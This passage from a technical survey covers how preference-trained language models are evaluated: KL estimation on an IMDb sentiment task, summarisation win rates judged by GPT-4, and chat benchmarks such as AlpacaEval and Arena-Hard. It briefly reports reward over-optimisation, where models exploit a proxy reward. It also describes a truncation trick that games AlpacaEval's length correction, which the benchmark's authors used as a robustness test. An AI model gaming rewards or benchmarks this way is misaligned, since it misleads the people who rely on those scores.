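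Their alternative uses the same samples. At each position in a sampled response, both models assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 for GPT-2. The researcher computes the exact KL divergence between these two next-token distributions and adds up the results along the response. Averaged over responses, the sum is an unbiased estimate of the sequence-level KL. It can't be negative, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple average. It needs no extra runs of the models, because they already compute these probabilities. On the IMDb task, it gave the most stable estimates of all the methods the three researchers tried. Rafailov and colleagues also defined their KL axis as a sum of per-step divergences.

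Some papers report KL per token instead of per sequence, which makes the figure much smaller. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a KL of 0.0183 per token for a DPO model whose reviews average 230 tokens. That is roughly 4 nats per review, which would fall between the two lowest PPO targets of the original experiment. Even within one paper, a model that learns to stop early has a lower KL per sequence because it writes less, so a careful report includes the mean response length.

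The KL is an average over responses that the trained model samples at its own probabilities, but greedy decoding (temperature zero) produces only one response per prompt. In the two-continuation example, greedy decoding would always produce the good continuation and give an estimate of 0.380, more than three times the true value. Zhang and colleagues warn that the log-ratio is a biased estimate under deterministic decoding. Lower temperatures cause a milder form of the same problem. Ziegler and colleagues avoided it by building the temperature of 0.7 into the reference model before training, so that they could sample from both models at their own probabilities.

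A model sometimes ends its text immediately, leaving an empty output. If the evaluation code records no tokens, the per-token average divides zero by zero, and the researcher has to decide how to handle the case. Leaving these cases out hides a failure, while entering zero makes the model's drift look smaller. Zhang and colleagues keep every prompt in the averages, run the classifier on empty text as on any other, and count an end-of-text token as one step if the model produced one. If a response has no tokens, they enter zero. They also report the share of non-empty outputs so that readers can judge the effect. That share was 99.9% for the DPO model and 96.4% for one of their other methods at one setting.

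### When more reward makes the model worse

Outside controlled tasks, training uses an estimate of the reward, and optimising that estimate too strongly can lower the true reward. Measuring this reward over-optimisation requires a second, trusted reward that is not used in the optimisation.

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the "proxy" reward models trained on its labels had 3 million to 3 billion. The researchers optimised against a proxy with PPO or best-of-N and tracked both scores as the KL divergence grew. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and in many runs fell.

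Simple curves fitted the gold score well. With $d$ for the square root of the KL, and $a$ and $b$ for constants that depend on the method and the proxy, they were

$$\text{best-of-}N:\; d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad \text{PPO}:\; d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant $a$ describes the early gain, and $b$ describes how fast over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, so halving $b$ doubles $d$ at the peak and quadruples the KL at which the gold score starts to fall. Larger proxy reward models and more labels delayed the decline.

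Two of their findings bear directly on reward-KL plots. PPO used far more KL than best-of-N to reach a similar gold score, so KL is a poor measure for comparing how hard different methods have optimised. In their setup, a KL penalty also worked much like stopping training early. It raised the proxy score at a given KL without improving the gold score, so a frontier drawn with the proxy score would have shown a false benefit.

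*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found the same problem in DPO-type methods, using Reddit summaries with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. As the KL grew, the win rates of DPO, IPO and SLiC rose and then fell, often before the end of the first pass over the data. GPT-4 is a less clean standard than a fixed gold model because its judgments have their own biases. Still, the same rise and fall appeared across several model sizes and many values of β, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one run.

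In the IMDb test, PPO with a learned reward model can over-optimise in this sense, and the plot would show this as a curve that bends downwards. This cannot happen when PPO uses the classifier's own scores, because the classifier is also used to measure success. If the classifier has a weakness, such as overrating strings of superlatives, a model that exploits it gets a higher score.

### Do people agree with the classifier?

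Ziegler and colleagues trained one model with the sentiment classifier as its reward and another on 5,000 human choices of the most positive continuation. Human raters preferred the second model's text 77% of the time, even though the first had successfully optimised its reward.

The margin partly reflects the set-up. The classifier was trained on product reviews but applied to fiction, a bigger mismatch than applying a general sentiment classifier to film reviews. The raters also came from the same company that had supplied the training choices, which favours the model trained on those choices. "Most positive" is also an imprecise standard. When choosing among four continuations, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the hired raters 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

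The IMDb test can show that a method optimises a given reward efficiently, and it does so more cleanly than any test with human raters. However, a high reward score is no evidence that readers would like the text. Deciding whether the reward is worth optimising requires human judgment.

### How recent papers use the test

GPT-2-large dates from 2019, but researchers still use this test to evaluate new methods because it takes little compute and its reward is known. Zhang and colleagues used it in 2026 to test CAST, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds small learned changes to its internal activations during generation. On 2,048 test prompts, CAST matched the reward of a DPO model at a per-token KL of about 0.0166, compared with 0.0183 for DPO, using only 256 trained parameters.

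CAST's advantage is small, and the comparison is uneven. The researchers interpolated from a curve of ten strengths for CAST, but had only one point for DPO, from a publicly released model they had not trained. A sweep over β might have found a better DPO point. The result does show that a very small intervention can reach the same region of the plot.

The same paper gives an example of two points that can't be ranked on a frontier plot. Adding one version of CAST to the DPO model gave a reward of 0.9405 at a KL of 0.0279, and adding a larger version gave 0.9453 at 0.0332. The larger version has more reward but also more drift, so neither dominates. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to name a winner at matched KL.

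Other work on controlling sentiment reports perplexity instead of drift. In *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) steer a model's choice of tokens during generation and report how often the text satisfies a classifier, along with its perplexity. Perplexity measures how predictable the text is to a language model, which makes it a more direct check on fluency than KL. But repetitive text is also predictable, so a model that writes the same bland praise every time could score well on both measures, while KL would reflect the lost variety.

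In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use the known reward differently, to test a method for estimating from existing preference pairs alone how often a trained model's responses would beat those of the reference model. On IMDb, they computed the true win rate for a DPO-trained model, 68.1%, by sampling from both models and applying the classifier. They then gave their estimator a wrong preference model, a wrong reference model, or both, and repeated each case 500 times at different sample sizes. The error became small with enough pairs when only one was wrong, but when both were wrong it stayed large and hardly improved beyond 800 pairs. A dataset labelled by people could not have provided this check, because the true win rate would have been unknown. To compare their training method with DPO and PPO, however, they used summaries and dialogue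 instead.

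## Testing summarisation by win rate

The summarisation test scores a model by how often raters prefer its summary of a Reddit post to the one the post's author wrote. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues developed the test at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and later papers use their data.

### The posts and the human comparisons

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Stiennon and colleagues started from a public set of about 3 million such posts. They removed duplicates, follow-up posts and some sensitive topics, and kept only posts from forums that a general reader would understand. They also required the author's summary to be 24 to 48 tokens long, to limit the effect of length on quality. This left 123,169 posts, of which they held out about 5%. Roughly two thirds of the posts are about relationships,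 so the test mostly measures how well a model summarises personal problems.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) uses Reddit posts for training instead of CNN/DailyMail, a more common dataset at the time, which pairs news articles with bullet-point highlights. Copying the first three sentences of a news article already gives a strong summary, while simple copying does poorly on Reddit posts.

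In "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback", labellers hired and trained for the task compared pairs of summaries. They first read each summary without the post and wrote down their interpretation, which exposed ambiguities. Then they read the post and recorded their preference on a 9-point confidence scale. They were instructed to look for the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style, in roughly that order of importance. The published dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

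Trained raters often disagree. On pairs of summaries from one supervised model, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. On another part of the data, taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but most pairs have only one label.

### Why researchers dropped ROUGE

ROUGE, which scores summaries by word overlap, takes almost no compute and was the standard measure before 2020. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time for pairs from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time for pairs from a model trained on human feedback. ROUGE was therefore no better than chance on the kind of model that a preference benchmark has to compare. Picking the longer summary matched labellers' preferences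 57% of the time for pairs from the larger supervised model and 56% of the time for pairs from the feedback model.

Optimising for ROUGE doesn't work well. In best-of-N selection, human preference peaked at a smaller N, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE than with a reward model.

Human raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the summaries people had written of their own posts 61% of the time. A supervised model ten times as large had a win rate of 43% against the same baseline.

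### Quality axes and the correction for length

A win rate doesn't reveal why raters prefer a summary, so Stiennon and colleagues also had labellers grade summaries from 1 to 7 on four axes:

- **Coverage:** how much of the important information in the post the summary includes.
- **Accuracy:** whether the post supports what the summary states. Any unsupported statement, however small, limits the score to 5.
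- **Coherence:** how easy the summary is to understand on its own.
- **Overall quality:** how well the summary represents the post, all things considered.

The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model received the top overall grade for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the authors' own summaries. It beat the supervised model on every axis, most clearly on coverage.

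A longer summary can cover more, so length is a confounder. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models converged to the longest length allowed. The reward model had an even stronger bias towards length. When a human editor improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version about 76% of the time, but the 6.7B reward model did so less than two thirds of the time.

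To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons. Its inputs are the identities of the two models and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. In symbols, with $q$ for a model's quality, $\ell$ for length and $\lambda$ for the fitted effect of length:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(q_A - q_B + \lambda \log \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\Big)$$

Setting the length term to zero gives the predicted win rate at equal length. If λ is 1 and a model's summaries are 25% longer than the references, the length term is 0.22 and a raw win rate of 70% becomes 65%. The actual correction also took roughly five points off the feedback models' win rates, leaving the 6.7B model at about 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size. The length-controlled win rate used for chat benchmarks comes from a similar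 regression.

The correction is reliable only where the lengths overlap, which is one reason for the limit of 24 to 48 tokens. On news articles, the Reddit-trained feedback models wrote about half as many tokens as models trained on news. For these articles, the researchers graded summaries on a 7-point scale instead of comparing them directly.

### DPO against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues replaced the human raters with GPT-4 and used the test to compare DPO with PPO. Both methods started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and learned from the human comparisons described above. A different SFT model had written the summaries in those comparisons, so DPO learned from text that its starting model had not produced. The researchers set β to 0.5 for DPO without meaningfully tuning it.

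"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" sampled summaries from each model at temperatures from 0 to 1 and had GPT-4 compare each one with the summary by the post's author, showing the two in random order. At temperature 0, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO about 57%, which was PPO's best result. PPO's win rate fell as the temperature rose, at worst to the level of GPT-J without fine-tuning, while DPO's held up much better. DPO's best win rate was also higher than best-of-N's. Further supervised training on the chosen summaries did not significantly improve on the SFT model.

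The size of DPO's lead depends on the sampling temperature. The lead is four points at temperature 0, and a test run only at temperature 1 would have shown a much larger one. Whether the larger lead matters depends on how the developer plans to sample from the model.

They also ran both models on CNN/DailyMail articles without further training:

| Win rate against the news highlights | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.25 |
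|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36% | 31% |
| PPO | 26% | 23% |

DPO kept its advantage over PPO on news, but both models lost to the highlights most of the time. Some of these losses may be due to length. Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit-trained models wrote news summaries of roughly 130 to 175 characters, while the highlights averaged 314. The DPO and PPO models learned from the same kind of short summary, so they probably had the same disadvantage.

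### The human study and the prompt that changed the winner

To check GPT-4's judgments, Rafailov and colleagues recruited 25 volunteers, mostly computer science students and recent graduates at Stanford. Every comparison paired a summary from PPO at temperature 0 with one from another model or setting. GPT-4 judged with two prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the post's most important points, and the concise prompt added that a good summary leaves out unimportant details.

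| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | DPO, temp. 0.25 | SFT, temp. 0.25 | PPO, temp. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people (%) | 58 | 43 | 17 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 concise (%) | 54 | 32 | 12 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 simple (%) | 47 | 27 | 13 |
| Agreement, GPT-4 concise and a person (%) | 67 | 79 | 85 |
| Agreement, GPT-4 simple and a person (%) | 70 | 77 | 86 |
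| Agreement, two people (%) | 65 | – | 87 |

People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's, and GPT-4 also chose DPO's more often with the concise prompt. With the simple prompt, it chose PPO's more often. The researchers had noticed that this prompt led GPT-4 to choose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The first column covers only 150 distinct pairs of summaries, so each GPT-4 win rate has a standard error of about four points, and neither is clearly different from 50%. Still, a paper that used only the simple prompt would have reported PPO as the winner.

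GPT-4 agreed with a person 67% to 70% of the time on the DPO comparison, depending on the prompt, and two people agreed with each other 65% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is a reasonable proxy for human raters. This is fair for a single comparison, since GPT-4 disagrees with a volunteer no more often than another volunteer does. But the overall win rate can still be wrong, because the simple prompt gave the wrong winner even though it had the higher agreement.

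A win rate is accurate only if the judge's disagreements with people cancel out. If all the percentages refer to the same judgments, GPT-4 with the simple prompt disagreed with people 30% of the time. It disagreed against DPO in about 20.5% of judgments and in DPO's favour in 9.5%, so it put DPO's win rate at 47%, 11 points below the 58% from people. With the concise prompt, GPT-4 disagreed slightly more often, 33% of the time, but the disagreements were split more evenly, at 18.5% and 14.5%.

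High agreement can also mean that the comparison was easy. People rejected PPO's temperature-1 summaries 83% of the time, so a judge that always chose the other summary would have agreed with them 83% of the time, only two points below GPT-4's 85%.

GPT-4 may also exaggerate how much preference training helps. Human raters preferred PPO's summaries to the SFT model's 57% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred them 68% of the time with the concise prompt and 73% with the simple one. However, this comparison is based on only 122 judgments, with one rater each.

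The study has two gaps as a validation of the main result. First, the researchers chose the concise prompt because its win rates were closer to those of the volunteers, so they used the same human judgments to pick the prompt and to validate it. Second, no pair included a Reddit author's summary, although the 61% and 57% are win rates against those summaries. GPT-4's win rates are at least consistent with each other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 61% and 57% against a common baseline imply that DPO should beat PPO about 54% of the time, which matches the result of GPT-4's direct comparison of the two with the same prompt.

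### Beating a weak reference

A win rate above 50% here means that a model's summaries were preferred more often than those Reddit users wrote of their own posts, not necessarily that the model summarises better than people in general. Labellers gave only 23% of the users' summaries the top grade. In one example from Stiennon and colleagues, a man describes his first ever date and mentions a three-year relationship in which he never went on one. His own summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which a reader could easily misunderstand.

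Labellers gave the news highlights an average grade of 5.54 out of 7, while the first three sentences of the article got 6.23. Length explains part of the gap, but the opening sentences still scored 5.68 after a correction for it. The researchers examined 20 cases in which labellers strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them, the highlights left out a key point, often because the editor assumed that the reader had seen the headline. In 10, the highlights contained information that was not in the article.

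A weak baseline also makes the differences between strong models look smaller. Zhang and colleagues ran the Reddit test on two pairs of publicly released models. DPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 62.1% for GPT-J and from 71.4% to 84.7% for the newer LION-Llama-3-8B. The second gain is smaller in percentage points (13 against 18) but slightly larger in Bradley-Terry scores (0.80 against 0.72). As win rates approach 100%, the test becomes less able to separate models, and comparing their summaries directly with each other becomes more informative.

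### Claims that the post does not support

A summary can be fluent and complete but still contain made-up claims. Neither of the judging prompts told GPT-4 to check claims against the post, though it sometimes did. It marked down one PPO summary for assuming that the writer wanted to lose weight, which was a reasonable assumption because the post came from a weight-loss forum.

Human raters also trade accuracy against coverage. Stiennon and colleagues discuss a post by a woman who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary included doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not expressed. The other was accurate but covered only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four of seven labellers chose the inaccurate summary. The researchers picked this case to illustrate the trade-off, so it doesn't show how often raters make it.

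Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, measured factual consistency directly. They used an entailment classifier, a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, and counted the summaries that followed from their posts. They also used Q², a separate score based on question answering. They compared OpenAI's published human-feedback summaries with those of two models of their own:

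| Model | Entailed (%) | Q² | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised T5-XXL | 94.1 | 74.3 | 28 |
| OpenAI's human-feedback model, 6.7B | 94.6 | 74.2 | 37 |
| T5-XXL trained with entailment as the reward | 99.4 | 77.6 | 27 |

The model whose summaries people strongly preferred to the authors' own was no more consistent than an ordinary supervised model. This is not a controlled comparison, since T5-XXL and OpenAI's model differ in architecture and pretraining. The human-feedback summaries are also a third longer, which gives them more chances to include an error, so their error rate per word may well be lower. OpenAI's labellers rated the feedback models as more accurate than OpenAI's supervised models. The evidence shows that a high win rate doesn't guarantee better consistency than supervised training gives, but not that preference training made the summaries less truthful.

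The 99.4% also needs a caveat, because the classifier that measured consistency supplied the reward during training. On Q², which was not used in training, the gain over the supervised model was only about three points. The classifier was also far more lenient than human raters, so 94% entailed does not mean 94% accurate. On a set of news articles, the classifier accepted 64% of the supervised model's summaries, while human raters, told to reject any slight deviation, found only 27% fully supported. For the entailment-trained model, the figures were 95% and 57%, so training improved consistency by both measures.

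In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) argue that people's overall preferences are a poor training signal for factual accuracy because raters weigh many things at once. They build preference pairs from two automatic consistency scores, keep only the pairs on which both scores agree, and train with DPO. They evaluate with different scores, which avoids the circularity in the 99.4% figure.

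Their results also show that decoding strongly affects consistency, which they measured automatically with AlignScore. On the Reddit posts, GPT-J scored 89.6 with beam search (which tracks several likely continuations and returns the most probable), 83.6 with greedy decoding and 60.3 with random sampling. Llama 3.2 3B was less sensitive, scoring 91.4, 90.7 and 83.7 respectively. Comparing two methods at different temperatures could therefore make a decoding effect look like a difference in truthfulness.

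### How recent papers run the test

Zhang and colleagues kept most of the 2023 design but changed the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared summaries of 512 posts with the posters' own, using the concise prompt almost word for word. It judged each pair in both orders, and a summary scored 1 for winning both times, 0.5 for winning once and 0 otherwise. All models used greedy decoding with at most 100 new tokens, and empty outputs stayed in the average. DPO's win rate with GPT-J, 62.1%, is close to the original 61%, but the judge and the trained model both differ, so the match may be a coincidence.

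CAST, the paper's own method, scored 61.7% with GPT-J, 0.4 points below DPO. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −3.9 to +3.1 points. A test of this size can therefore barely detect a gap of four points, which was DPO's original lead over PPO.

In *DPL*, Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-3-mini on the same human comparisons and used both a model judge and a reward model to compare their method with SFT, ORPO, SimPO and KTO. They also used the labellers' confidence ratings, which most methods discard, to separate strong preferences from weak ones. Adding a reward model as a second measure takes few resources, but it may have the same bias towards length as OpenAI's reward model.

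### What to fix and report

- **Posts:** the number of test posts, and any filter on the length of the authors' summaries. The same posts should go to every method.
- **Baseline:** the authors' summaries, so that results are comparable with earlier work, plus a direct comparison between the two leading methods.
- **Decoding:** the temperature and the token limit. If the model will run at a higher temperature in use, test it there as well.
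- **Judge:** the exact version and the full prompt. DeepSeek doesn't publish fixed versions of the model that Zhang and colleagues used, so they saved every request and response.
- **Order:** both orders for each pair, with a stated rule for split decisions, ties and malformed replies.
- **Human check:** a sample of the same comparisons that produce the headline score, including some with the authors' summaries. Report the win rate by human judgment next to the judge's, as well as their agreement. Choose the prompt on separate data.
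- **Length:** the mean length for each method and for the references, and a win rate corrected for length if they differ.
- **Factual consistency:** a separate score from a measure that played no part in training, with a small human check of how strict that measure is.

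## Testing dialogue with the standard chat benchmarks

The standard chat tests work much like the summarisation test, but with prompts on any subject. The prompts, the baseline and the judge differ from test to test:

| Test | Prompts | Compared with | Usual judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH dialogue | Single-message part of the test set | The chosen response in the data | GPT-4 | Win rate |
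| MT-Bench | 80, with two turns each | Nothing | GPT-4 | Mean grade, 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts | 500 | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 | Win rate |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, creative writing | 250 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 | Win rate |

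### Anthropic's dialogue data

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (HH) contains about 170,000 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Each conversation ends with two responses from a language model and a label for the one a person preferred. Rafailov and colleagues used the test conversations in which the person had written only one message. Each trained model replied, and GPT-4 chose between its reply and the preferred response. A win rate of 50% therefore means a model does as well as the better of two responses from the unnamed model that wrote them for the dataset.

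No SFT model existed for this data, so the researchers made one by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses, then trained it with DPO. Among the methods that needed little compute, only DPO beat the chosen responses more than half the time. It kept most of its lead at different sampling temperatures. Its win rate peaked early in training and then fell slightly, and the researchers wondered whether this was over-optimisation.

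The comparison between DPO and PPO is indirect. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO model trained on the same data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in, because it selects for the same kind of learned reward that PPO optimises. Sampling more than 128 responses brought no further gain, and DPO matched or beat the best-of-128 results.

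Best-of-128 shows what a reward model can achieve without PPO's training difficulties, but not how a well-tuned PPO run would have done, since PPO can move much further from the reference model. The HH result is therefore weak evidence that DPO beats PPO at dialogue, though it is good evidence that DPO improves on the responses in its training data. The human check on GPT-4's judgments also covered only Reddit summaries. GPT-4's judgments replaced human ratings of helpfulness, not harmlessness, although the dataset covers both.

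### MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of 80 handwritten questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, role play, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Another asks for the value of $4x^3 - 9x - 14$ at $x = 2$, and its follow-up asks for an $x$ that makes the expression zero. The value at $x = 2$ is zero, so a model that answers the first part correctly already has a solution to the second.

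GPT-4 grades each answer out of 10, and the score is the mean of the 160 grades. To grade the follow-up answer, it gets the whole conversation in one prompt, because it had trouble finding the earlier answer when the researchers split the turns into separate prompts.

The judge has no baseline answer to compare against, so the score depends heavily on how strictly it grades. Meng and colleagues got a score of 6.3 for their Mistral 7B SFT model with GPT-4 as the judge, and 4.8 for the same model with GPT-4 Turbo. With GPT-4 Turbo, all nine preference methods they applied to that model scored between 5.4 and 6.0. In the Instruct setup, the nine methods scored between 6.2 and 6.6. If two of the 160 grades fell from 9 to 1, the score would drop by 0.1, which is a large part of the gaps between methods.

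MT-Bench also separates better-known models poorly. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, computed 95% confidence intervals for 20 chat models on three tests. The two models' intervals did not overlap for 22.6% of pairs on MT-Bench, 83.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 87.4% on Arena-Hard. The researchers built Arena-Hard, but the gap between MT-Bench and the other two tests is too large for that to matter much. MT-Bench is useful for distinguishing weak chat models from strong ones, but it is a poor way to choose between DPO and a closely related method.

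### AlpacaEval 2

The 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2 come from five datasets. Its developers chose them to resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford. The prompts are fairly simple requests in English. Each comes with a stored answer from GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, receives the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

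Length has a large effect on the raw score. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own normal answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%. A preference method can therefore look better because it makes answers longer.

### Deriving the length-controlled win rate

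Dubois and colleagues correct for this much as Stiennon and colleagues did for summaries, by using a logistic regression to predict the win rate at equal length. Theirs has three terms inside the logistic function:

$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt difficulty}}\Big)$$

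Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ the baseline, and $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ the lengths of their answers to prompt $x$. Dividing the length difference by its standard deviation $s$ puts it on a standard scale. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so once an answer is much longer than the baseline's, adding more text barely changes the length term. The number $\gamma_x$ describes how hard it is to beat the baseline on prompt $x$, and the $\psi$ values let this difficulty affect some models more than others.

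The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit the regression to all models on the leaderboard together, with $\psi_m - \psi_b$ fixed at 1. Keep only the $\gamma_x$ values.
2. For each model separately, fit the model, length and difficulty coefficients to its 805 judgments. The baseline never changes, so its own coefficients merge into the model's.
3. Set the length term to zero, compute the probability for every prompt, and average:

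$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Because each model has its own fit, adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the older scores. The result still behaves like a win rate, in that a model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 40% into 60%.

In an invented example, the prompt has neutral difficulty, so the third term is zero. The model term is −0.4, and the length term is +0.4 because the answer is longer than the baseline's. The raw prediction is σ(0), or 50%. Removing the length term gives the controlled prediction, σ(−0.4), or 40.1%. If the answer had been shorter than the baseline's, with a length term of −0.4, the raw prediction would have been σ(−0.8), or 31.0%, and the controlled prediction would still have been 40.1%.

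A second prompt, on which the baseline is easier to beat, has a difficulty term of +1 and the same length term of +0.4. The raw prediction is 73.1% and the controlled one is 64.6%. A benchmark of these two prompts would have a raw win rate of 61.6% and a length-controlled one of 52.3%. The correction is a little smaller on the second prompt because the logistic curve is flatter away from 50%.

On the March 2024 leaderboard, the baseline's answers averaged 2,049 characters. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters and had a raw win rate of 15.8%. A Mistral model trained with DPO and using best-of-16 sampling averaged 2,616 characters and had a raw win rate of 34.9%. After the correction for length, GPT-4's win rate was 30.2% and the Mistral model's was 30.0%.

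### What the correction assumes and what it leaves in

The regression treats the whole effect of length as bias, but a longer answer can win because it contains more of what the user needs. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer. In its experiments, length affected the judge through information mass. If so, setting the length term to zero removes credit for useful detail as well as padding. The paper's alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

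A second assumption is that extra length has the same effect on the log-odds for every prompt. Three more paragraphs may improve an essay and worsen the answer to a yes-or-no question, but the formula has only one length coefficient per model.

The regression also works only if the length difference varies from prompt to prompt. If a model's answers were far longer than the baseline's on every prompt, the tanh would always be close to 1. The length term would then be nearly constant, and the regression could not separate it from the model term, so the model might keep much of its unfair advantage.

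A cheat could exploit the opposite pattern by cutting a model's answers to a few characters, except where an answer clearly beats the baseline at a similar length. Short answers then always lose, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. They now shrink the length coefficient slightly during fitting, which lowers the corrected score to 12.2%.

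They also compared the regression with two simpler corrections. Length balancing averages two win rates, one for prompts where the model's answer is longer and one for prompts where it is shorter. Length normalisation divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference.

| Score | Gain from the cutting trick (points) | Change under prompts for short or long answers (%) | Correlation with human rankings |
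|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (length-controlled) | 8.5 | 10 | 0.98 |
| Length balancing | 40.8 | 15 | 0.95 |
| Length normalisation | 3.6 | 15 | 0.96 |
| No correction | 0.0 | 26 | 0.94 |

The third column is the standard deviation of a model's score across concise, normal and verbose prompting, relative to the size of the score. With regression, scores vary least and correlate best with human rankings, but verbosity still affects them. Claude 2.1 gained five points when told to give more detail, though some of that gain may come from better answers.

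The regression adjusts the score only for length. A model still gains from using more bulleted lists, headings or bold text if the judge likes them, and from having a style similar to the judge's own. Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could include extra terms for such features, and Arena-Hard now does this for formatting.

### Arena-Hard v0.1

Arena-Hard draws its prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Li and colleagues started with 200,000 prompts, removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, and grouped the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than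 six qualities and topics with an average below five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

This selection favours technical work. Game development and mathematical proofs scored high, while a topic on flirty text messages scored low, so a model that converses pleasantly can still do badly on Arena-Hard.

The baseline is GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, reprints the judge's instructions. The judge first writes its own answer, then compares both responses with it and corrects any mistakes. Next, it considers whether the responses are helpful, relevant and concise, and creative where the prompt calls for it. It chooses one of five verdicts, ranging from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. It judges each pair in both orders, giving 1,000 verdicts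 per model.

Yorke (2026) explains in *Behind Aggregate Scores* that a strong win has three times the weight of a slight one, while a tie gives each side half a win. Suppose a model gets 100 strong wins, 300 slight wins, 100 ties, 300 slight losses and 200 strong losses. Its weighted wins are 300 + 300 + 50 = 650 out of a total weight of 1,600, or 40.6%. With equal weights it would score 45%. The weighting lowers the score of a model that is usually competitive but sometimes fails badly.

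Li and colleagues then fit a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts for all models and resample the verdicts many times to get a confidence interval. Each model is compared only with the baseline, so the fitted win rate equals the weighted share above, and the fit becomes useful only once it includes other terms.

Those terms are the basis of **style control**, which adds the differences in answer length and in the density of headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry formula. Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, uses the same approach for human votes and divides the length difference by the combined length of the two answers. The difference between 500 and 520 tokens is then 0.02 and that between 20 and 40 tokens is 0.33, whereas AlpacaEval's regression would treat the two gaps alike.

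To test style control, Li and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct different instructions about how to write:

| Instruction | Score without style control (%) | Score with style control (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| More detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Chattier | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| More Markdown formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| No Markdown formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |

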